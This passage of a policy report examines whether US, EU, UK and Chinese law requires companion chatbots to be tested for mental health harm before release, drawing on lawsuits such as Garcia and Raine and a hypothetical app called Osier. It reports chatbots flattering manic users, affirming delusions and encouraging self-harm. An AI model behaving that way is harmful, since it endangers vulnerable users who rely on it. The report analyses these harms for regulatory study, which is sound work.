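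The ban on unfair practices can apply to a company that makes no promises about its product. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. In 2023 the agency used this power against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC alleged, among other failings, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. In a similar case against a chatbot company, the FTC would need evidence of actual or likely injury as well as a failure to test.

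The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of these bans. But it can obtain an order requiring regular testing and seek fines if the company disobeys. Such an order would create a binding duty to test, but only for that company.

### Therapist characters and the FTC's questions

In June 2025 a coalition of consumer, disability, labour and digital rights groups filed complaints about companies promoting chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. According to MLex's *AI chatbots should be probed, US digital rights organizations say* (2025), the complaints went to the FTC and to the attorney general and therapist licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said the chatbots had already caused physical and emotional damage. A chatbot that falsely claims to hold a licence is deceptive even if its advice is good,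 so regulators could act on this complaint without asking anyone to test the advice.

Three months later, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they evaluate their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Each company had 45 days to report how it measures, tests and monitors for harm "before and after deployment". The companies also had to report how they approve characters, including those that users create, and how they make money from users' engagement. The FTC was concerned that a chatbot designed to talk like a friend could get private information from children or instruct them in dangerous acts.

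The orders did not require any company to run tests. A company that had done no testing could comply by saying so, although that admission would undermine any advertising that promised safety. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC's December 2020 orders to social media and video companies led to a staff report in September 2024.

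The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on their own consumer protection laws. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded safety claims, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that it released successive models with too little safety testing. Their evidence includes the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims.

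To win, a state might need to show only that OpenAI lacked support for what it told parents, not that the company had a duty to test.

### What would the bills in Congress require?

Most chatbot bills in Congress rely on age checks, bans or lawsuits instead of tests. This table describes four bills as introduced in autumn 2025 and a more recent Senate draft.

| Proposal | Main duty | Test before release? | Status in December 2026 |
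|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Use reasonable care in design and give adequate warnings, or pay for the resulting harm | Not expressly | Not enacted |
| GUARD Act | Check ages and keep minors off AI companions | No | Not enacted |
| CHAT Act | Check ages, get parents' consent for minors, watch for suicidal thoughts and alert parents | No | Not enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Put the most powerful systems through a federal evaluation programme before deployment | Yes, for large-scale dangers such as loss of control | Not enacted |
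| Senate draft on advanced models | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Under negotiation | No text published by mid-September |

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would do the most for adults harmed by a chatbot. It would give people a federal right to sue AI developers under rules much like those for other products. A company that skipped an obvious test would find it harder to argue that it designed its chatbot with reasonable care.

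The GUARD Act could discourage testing. It would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide or self-harm. Prosecutors would find it easier to convict a company that had discovered the problem in its own tests than one that had never tested for it, unless they could show that the second company had deliberately avoided learning of it.

The Senate draft would let the government block the release of some models. It would cover only the most advanced models, and a company could challenge a decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the negotiators, wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Another negotiator, Ted Cruz, said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats.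 A model could therefore pass every test under such a law and still encourage a depressed user's harmful ideas.

Other proposals deal more directly with children. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control. The next month the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized a different bill, the CHATBOT Act, for imposing a single approach to parenting (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). A duty to test products would avoid that objection because it would apply to companies and leave family rules alone.

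In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. The House had already passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* does not indicate that the draft would require testing. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

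### Could Congress cancel the states' testing duties?

The Senate draft would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws, and its effect on testing would depend on which ones. If it overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk, it would override California's SB 53 but not Adam's Law. If it overrode all state AI laws, companies would no longer have to assess companion chatbots for risks to children, and the federal duty that replaced those laws would not cover such risks.

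Broad federal pre-emption would affect many states. Gluck and Fryc count nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Companies fairly complain about having to comply with dozens of different rules, but Congress could address this by setting one national testing duty before cancelling the state rules. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws included no such duty, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. President Trump later issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

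Pre-emption can also remove a person's right to sue. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval of a medical device blocks most state lawsuits over its design. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it had allowed such suits over a device that reached the market through the less demanding 510(k) route. Congress could offer chatbot companies a similar deal, with fewer lawsuits for those that pass strict federal tests. That would be a bad deal for users if the tests covered only catastrophes but companies were protected from lawsuits over every kind of harm.

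### Is failing to test a wrong in itself?

Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells Osier over three weeks that he hardly sleeps and plans to put his savings into a business. Osier praises his energy. The man then stops taking his medication and ends up in hospital. He could sue Osier's maker on three grounds.

| Claim | What he would argue | How a missing test could help him |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A less flattering Osier would have been safer at a reasonable cost | The maker has no data to defend the design it chose |
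| Failure to warn | The maker should have warned that Osier can encourage manic thinking | A cheap test would have revealed the danger, so the maker could have known about it |
| Negligence | The maker took less care than a reasonable company would | Skipping a test that other companies run may be careless |

The details vary by state. In California, once a user shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That makes test results especially valuable to the maker there.

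Courts usually treat a failure to test as evidence for one of these claims, not as a separate wrong. In Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court refused to recognize an independent duty to run long-term tests whose results nobody could know. The man would therefore have to show what a reasonable test would have found, that a reasonable company would then have changed Osier or warned him, and that this would probably have kept him well.

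His chances of winning a claim over the missing test depend on how often Osier fails. If it encourages 30 of every 100 simulated users with mania, almost any test would have exposed the problem. If it does so in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would have had only about a 10% chance of catching it. A civil court would normally require him to show that a test would more likely than not have caught the problem, so in the second case he would probably lose that claim even though Osier did encourage him.

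### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this assumes that a chatbot counts as a product, but product liability law traditionally covers physical goods. Megan Garcia's lawsuit was an early test of that assumption. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI. That October she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging that they had put a dangerous product on the market without adequate protection for children.

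In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction gives companies more reason to test a chatbot's design, for instance by checking whether it becomes more flattering over a long conversation, because skipping such tests exposes them to the claims that can proceed.

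The companies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument. More precisely, Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, so the companies could raise the issue again with more evidence. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what Character Technologies should have tested, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

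### Raine v. OpenAI

Testing is more central to the Raines' case. They sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege in their complaint that Sam Altman moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months.

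Even if that is true, the Raines would still have to show what the missing months of testing would have revealed. By the time Adam died in April 2025, GPT-4o had been public for about eleven months and OpenAI had updated it. But the launch is only part of their case. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline and never stopped it. Bloomberg Government also reports an allegation that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, a safer design was already available, and the Raines would not need a test to show that.

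OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). It also blamed misuse, according to TechSpot, citing terms of service under which users may not ask for advice about suicide or self-harm and should not treat ChatGPT as their only source of facts.

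The causation defence is the more serious of the two. Adam may have been at risk whatever ChatGPT did, and a court can't know what would have happened without it. But the 100 referrals are weaker evidence than they seem, because a chatbot can recommend help and still do harm in the same conversation. Varadarajan and colleagues also found no link between such suggestions and people contacting a professional. The misuse defence works best when the maker could not have foreseen the use, but a rule against asking about suicide suggests that OpenAI did foresee it.

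The case has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026, a judge combined it with 11 others for pretrial purposes and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI supported the plan, and the Raines opposed it. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four of the plaintiffs' lawyers to lead the litigation and six to a steering committee (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). Four more suits filed in October will probably join the group.

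### Free speech and platform immunity

A free-speech defence may work better for bad information than for harmful design. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the book's contents and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A chatbot company could make the same argument if its product described a poisonous mushroom as safe. The injured user could reply that the chatbot, unlike a book, wrote its answer for one person and that the company had chosen how confident the answer should sound.

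OpenAI faces the free-speech question in another case. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped plan it, and has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI also argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

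Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as publishers of what other people post. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character Technologies might have a better argument about the character descriptions that users write, but its model still produces the conversation. Even social media companies, which mainly carry other people's posts, have struggled with this defence. Atkins (2025) reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* that a California judge rejected it and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial.

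The First Amendment could also defeat a testing law. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California rule that made online businesses report on whether their designs could expose children to harmful content. The court thought the rule probably forced companies to express opinions about speech. A company could cite that decision to challenge the risk assessments in Adam's Law. California could answer that its new law concerns how a company's own product affects children, and that the assessments stay private. A law requiring a fixed safety test might be easier to defend than one requiring companies to say what they think is harmful.

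### Do damages make companies test?

The threat of damages encourages a company to test when it expects to pay for harms it fails to find. Suppose a chatbot flaw will lead to one death, and a successful lawsuit by the family would cost the company $10 million. If the family has a 10% chance of suing and winning, the flaw costs the company $1 million on average. Running 300,000 simulated conversations, at about $330,000, would be worthwhile if they had at least a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw and it was cheap to fix. If the family's chance were only 2%, the expected cost would be $200,000, and even a test certain to find the flaw would cost more than it saved. The 2% figure may be closer to the truth for many harms, because families often cannot see the conversations or prove their effect.

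Testing also creates records. If Osier's maker finds that the app encourages manic users and launches it anyway, a jury could conclude from the test report that the company knowingly ignored the danger, which in California can justify punitive damages on top of compensation. The Raines have already used OpenAI's written rules for its models this way, amending their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of recklessness. A cautious company might respond by testing less, describing results vaguely or having its lawyers run the tests to try to keep the reports confidential.

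Avoiding records is risky, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about. A company that tests, fixes what it finds and records its reasons has a good defence to a negligence claim. Records are most damaging when they show that a company found a serious danger and did nothing, and the law should not make that easy. Legislators could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring every company to keep the same records, as Adam's Law does for children, and by making a missing assessment count against a company in court.

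Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and a court can let a buyer take its technology free of many old claims. Two days after the filing, a large group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They reserved the right to object but did not ask for particular tests. If they object, they could ask the court to approve the sale only on condition that a safety assessment is done before the buyer offers the characters to the public again.

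## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China require?

China requires a company that launches a companion chatbot to assess its safety and send the government a report. The European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom usually let a company launch the same chatbot without testing its effect on users' mental health, if the company makes no medical claim. The EU's strict testing rules apply mainly to medical products and to the developers of the most capable AI models.

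### Medical devices and high-risk AI in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease, including mental illness. The maker's claims matter most, as they do in the United States. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* explains that advertisements count as well as instructions, and that a product can be a device even if it also has non-medical uses. Official guidance treats software meant to "assess, monitor, and manage depression" as a device, but not software for lifestyle and well-being. Both kinds may offer mood questionnaires and exercises, so it can be hard to tell them apart.

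Every device maker must evaluate clinical evidence before sale. Makers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, then declare compliance themselves. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in a higher class, and an independent organization called a notified body must certify it before sale. A chatbot that treats depression would probably need that certificate.

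A medical AI system that needs outside certification is also "high-risk" under the AI Act. Its provider must test it before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, but they must suit the system's purpose.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI were in force by late July 2026. A European Parliament summary gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws, which include the device rules. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. A therapy chatbot sold as a device must still meet the device rules in the meantime.

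Two other parts of the AI Act already apply to chatbots with no medical purpose. Since February 2025 the act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if the systems distort behaviour in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that nudges people with mental disabilities to harm themselves. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those intended to have it, so a company that never tests its chatbot may violate the ban unknowingly.

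Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure users know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission's guidelines suggest that one notice at the start may not be enough for someone in distress or at risk of becoming attached to the AI.

### Must model developers test for everyday mental health harm?

The AI Act also regulates the models inside chatbots. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate and reduce "systemic risk", which the act defines to include large-scale negative effects on public health. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, and others must show compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

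The code's safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before a developer puts a model on the market. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every assessment must cover:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

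The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that encourages delusions by flattering one manic user after another, without any strategy, does not fit this definition well.

Elsewhere, the code includes "public mental health" among the examples that developers must draw on when they list possible risks. Each developer then decides which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

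A chatbot with 100 million European users could easily meet the conditions on impact and scale. The condition on capabilities is harder to meet, because much weaker models also encourage delusions. Newer models generally did better than older ones in the SIM-VAIL tests, so a developer could argue that this risk falls as models improve. Critics could reply that a more capable model is more persuasive and attracts more users. The code partly supports the critics, since it lists the number of users as a possible source of risk and tells developers to interpret the rules in light of their purpose.

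A developer could therefore follow the code without running any mental health tests, although it would have to consider the risk and be able to explain its decision to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. If it classified the risk as systemic, its tests would have to reflect how people will use the model, and independent outside evaluators would normally have to run some of them. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer would still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, using criteria it had written.

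The code's requirements are firmer for harm that has already happened. A developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. It must also consider these incidents when it assesses later models. Several reports of psychosis could make it hard for a developer to leave mental health out of its next assessment.

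### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software such as AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A psychotic episode that a psychiatrist had diagnosed would count, but loneliness alone would not.

The directive requires a maker to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the maker was careful, but it does not require any test before release. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively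 difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

Companies have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A company cannot use this defence merely because it did not test for a defect that could have been discovered. Published tests already simulate users with psychosis and mania, so a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have found a chatbot's tendency to encourage such symptoms.

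A chatbot company might argue instead, as in the United States, that its chatbot's words are information and not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the old liability rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot user could respond that the software is the product and that its design caused the harmful reply. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

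### Can Osier launch in the EU without a test?

Suppose Osier's maker launches the companion app in the EU in January 2027, as a text-only service with no medical claim.

| EU law | Does it apply? | What must Osier's maker test before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | No, because Osier has no medical purpose | Nothing |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | No, because Osier is neither a device nor on the act's list of high-risk uses | Nothing |
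| AI Act's duties on the most capable models | Only to the developer of the rented model | Nothing; the developer may have to test the model |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if Osier injures someone | Nothing, but skipping tests increases the risk of liability |

None of the four laws requires anyone to test Osier itself for mental health harm before launch. The developer assesses its model and might consider how apps will use it, but need not test Osier's warm persona, memory or suicide filter. Osier's maker would not take on the developer's duties by writing system instructions. Under Commission guidelines, a company generally takes on those duties only if it retrains a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

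If Osier added a voice feature that inferred sadness from the sound of a user's voice, it would be using biometric data to recognize emotions, which is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. From December 2027, its maker would have to test it before release. Inferring the same sadness from typed words would not trigger that duty, although the effect on the user could be identical.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation might partly fill the gap. It requires makers of consumer products to analyse the risks before sale, and the AI Act's preamble calls it a "safety net" for AI systems that are not high-risk. It is unclear whether an online chatbot counts as a product under this regulation. If it does, Osier's maker would have to write a risk analysis but might not have to run new tests.

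In the EU, the man with bipolar disorder whom Osier encouraged in the earlier example could seek compensation for his illness without showing that the maker was careless. He could not recover the savings he put into his business, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses.

### ChatGPT has a stricter duty

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of very large online services, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, sets special duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical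 impact on those risks. Independent auditors check their compliance each year.

These duties normally start four months after the EU lists a service, so they would start around the end of December 2026. They may then be the EU's clearest requirement to consider a general assistant's effect on mental health before an update. But they do not prescribe a test or a pass mark, and OpenAI would decide whether an update was critical.

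### Are the EU's rules too weak?

Negreiro and Anaç, writing for the European Parliament's research service in May 2026, noted that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions. Saar also examines a regulatory gap in *Deathly Chatbots under the AI Act*, asking how the act would treat a chatbot made purely for entertainment after a user's suicide. Osier's maker can obey the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, the duty to disclose AI and the liability rules without ever simulating a user in crisis. Defenders of the current law can answer that these rules already cover companions, and the rules do give regulators and victims a way to act after harm occurs.

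Another criticism is that the EU postponed the high-risk duties just before they were due to start. The European Parliament's reason was to have the necessary standards ready first. That is a fair reason to delay technical requirements that companies cannot yet interpret, but it is less convincing for basic testing, which companies can do with methods researchers have already published. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's May 2026 guidelines on which systems are high-risk as a draft.

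The EU may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. A small unit can still demand documents, and companies do most of the testing. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit must also watch for biological weapons and cyberattacks, so it probably cannot spend much time on companionship.

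### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom. Under its 2025 guidance, whether a digital mental health product counts as a device depends on whether its maker intends a medical purpose and whether the software does enough to qualify. A chatbot that uses a person's answers to assess or treat an anxiety disorder probably would count, while an app that displays a leaflet about anxiety probably would not. Osier would again fall outside the rules because its maker offers it only for companionship.

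Software regulated as a medical device does not always need an outside check. Under long-standing rules in Great Britain, much medical software is in Class I, so its maker can declare that it complies and register it with the MHRA. The EU's newer rules put most such software in higher classes. The MHRA has planned to do the same, which would address the main criticism of its present approach. Until then, it can act against unsafe devices after sale, but this does not protect the first people those devices harm.

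The MHRA runs a trial scheme called the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through problems that existing device rules handle poorly. Its first round, announced in 2024, included software that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from official guidelines. One aim was to learn how to detect and reduce invented answers. A second round included tools for taking clinical notes and supporting obesity treatment. The Airlock helps the MHRA decide what evidence to ask for, but participation is voluntary and does not authorize a product for sale. Because the scheme covers only a handful of medical tools, it also cannot show how the public will use AI companions.

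The Online Safety Act 2023 covers some chatbots that are not devices. Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in November 2024 that the act applies when users can share chatbots or their outputs with other users, or when a chatbot searches several websites. The act therefore covers a platform like Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, but not Osier, which talks to each user privately and does not search the web.

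Covered companies must assess the risk of illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide. If children are likely to use the service, companies must also assess the risk of content that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. A new service can open to the public before it is assessed, because its first assessment is due within three months after launch. An existing service must complete an assessment before making any significant change to its design. Ofcom does not approve services in advance. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases can ask a court to block access.

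Critics objected that a private chatbot could encourage a child to harm herself without falling under the act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with the most extreme replies, but it would leave out much of the harm that patients and families have reported, because it is legal for a chatbot to praise a manic user's business plan or agree with a delusion.

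### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates companion chatbots by what they do. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued final rules on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that imitate human personality and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Services for customer support, factual questions, work or education are not covered unless they involve such interaction. The rules would cover Osier in China even though it makes no medical claim.

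A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a service or adds a human-like feature. It must do so again when new technology significantly changes the service, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Latham & Watkins read the launch rule as requiring an assessment beforehand, but City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules, says only that the duty applies "when" a provider launches. App stores must check the assessment and refuse to list apps that break the rules, so an app maker needs to finish the assessment before launch under either reading. A company that offers its chatbot only on a website could more easily argue that it doesn't have to.

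The assessment must cover how the service recognizes and responds to users in extreme situations, its training data, and its protections for children and older people. It must also cover users' ages, time spent on the service and complaints, but a new service has no such data yet. Emotional dependence is not on the list, although time spent could be a rough sign of it. The rules set no pass mark for recognizing a crisis.

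Provincial regulators review the reports in writing once a year. They can order a new assessment and inspect the provider if it has not assessed its service properly. The rules do not require regulators to approve a report before the service launches.

China's broader rules on generative AI come closer to a fixed test. A 2024 technical document tells providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank and have people judge the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including harm to physical and mental health. Many of the other risks concern political content, discrimination and commercial misconduct, so a chatbot could pass while doing badly on the few questions about health.

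### What must a Chinese companion do about dependence and self-harm?

Providers may not flatter users so much that the users become dependent or addicted and damage their real relationships. They also may not make it a goal of the service to replace human contact or encourage dependence. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that AI is writing the replies. Providers must also send every user a reminder after each two hours of continuous use. Regulators will have to judge when flattery has become excessive.

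The rules forbid content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. If a user becomes extremely upset, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must collect these contact details at registration.

The December 2025 draft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed, would have required a human to take over conversations about self-harm, but the final rules omit this requirement. A person might handle a crisis better than a chatbot, but a service with millions of users would need many trained staff, and users may say less if they expect a stranger to join the conversation. Calling an emergency contact also has risks, for example when a user is afraid of the relative they named.

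The strictest rules protect minors. Providers cannot offer them virtual partners or relatives, and users under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. The ban on virtual partners depends only on what the provider offers, so it applies regardless of test results.

### Do China's rules go too far, or not far enough?

China's AI companion rules immediately prompted Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots, according to Caixin Global's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). The decision alone does not show whether the companies removed risky products they could not defend or withdrew features that helped lonely people because the rules were vague.

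The most common criticism of the rules is that they are vague. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* found parts of the draft very hard to turn into concrete measures. 董 and 汪 (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that "emotional interaction" in the final version is too abstract and could bring ordinary customer service under strict rules. They would look at whether a service builds a lasting relationship with a particular user. The final rules partly address this concern by excluding customer service that does not involve ongoing emotional interaction, but a general assistant that people use for both work and comfort remains a hard case.

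The same scholars object that the rules base special protection on age, not mental condition, so a healthy 70-year-old gets extra safeguards that a 30-year-old with a history of psychosis does not. They propose that providers assess each user's vulnerability before turning on features such as a customized romantic partner, and limit those features for people at high risk. This screening could complement product testing. If tests showed that Osier is dangerous for people with mania, screening could keep them away from its riskiest features.

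Screening would also give companies sensitive psychiatric information, and people could lie to keep a companion they love. 董 and 汪 would let users challenge a result and have a person review it, and would ban companies from using the result for advertising profiles or pricing. Those safeguards would reduce the privacy risk but would not make a short questionnaire accurate.

The scholars also want separate duties for companies that supply models and companies that run apps. The Chinese rules do not clearly distinguish between the two, so a regulator could hold a model's developer responsible for a persona the developer never saw.

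Chen Liang, a law dean who supports the rules, argues in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) that they will shift competition between companies away from maximizing immersion and engagement. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute accepts that supporting standards are still needed. These could supply the missing tests and pass marks.

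Fines may do little to enforce the rules. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A company with a popular AI companion could easily pay that. Regulators can also order the company to stop offering the service, which is a much stronger threat.

The rules also require chatbots to avoid content that endangers national honour or contradicts "socialist core values". A Chinese company with limited staff may put more effort into avoiding political mistakes than into preventing emotional harm. Another country could copy the duties on crisis response and dependence without these political controls.

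### Who can stop a release?

The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended more independent oversight than most of these laws provide. In its 2024 guidance on large AI models in health, it advises governments to have an agency assess and, where resources permit, approve models meant for health care. It also recommends mandatory independent audits after release when companies deploy a model on a large scale, with results published for each group of users. The guidance is not binding unless a government turns it into law.

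| Regime | What triggers a duty | Who assesses | Who can block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | A medical purpose | The maker in Class I, otherwise a notified body as well | The notified body, by refusing a certificate |
| EU high-risk AI duties, from 2027 and 2028 | A device that needs outside certification, or a listed use | The provider, and a notified body for some systems | The notified body, where certification is required |
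| EU duties on the most capable models | Systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The Commission, by restricting a model |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The company, then an auditor | Nobody approves updates in advance |
| EU product liability | An injury | A court, afterwards | Nobody |
| UK device law | A medical purpose | The maker in Class I, otherwise an approved body as well | The approved body, above Class I |
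| UK Online Safety Act | Content shared between users, or web search | The company, under Ofcom's supervision | Nobody approves launches in advance; a court can restrict access later |
| China's companion rules | Ongoing emotional interaction | The provider, which reports to the regulator | App stores, by refusing an app; regulators can suspend a service |

China's trigger fits companion chatbots best, because a company cannot escape it by avoiding medical language. But Osier's maker would write its own assessment, and an app store would check only that the assessment exists. In the EU, a notified body would examine the evidence much more closely, but only if the maker decided to sell Osier as a treatment.

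## What do company promises and voluntary standards require?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test new AI systems before release and involve outside experts. The promise covered misuse, national security and risks to society such as discrimination, but did not mention users' mental health. It applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking it. More companies signed later, but xAI and Character.AI did not.

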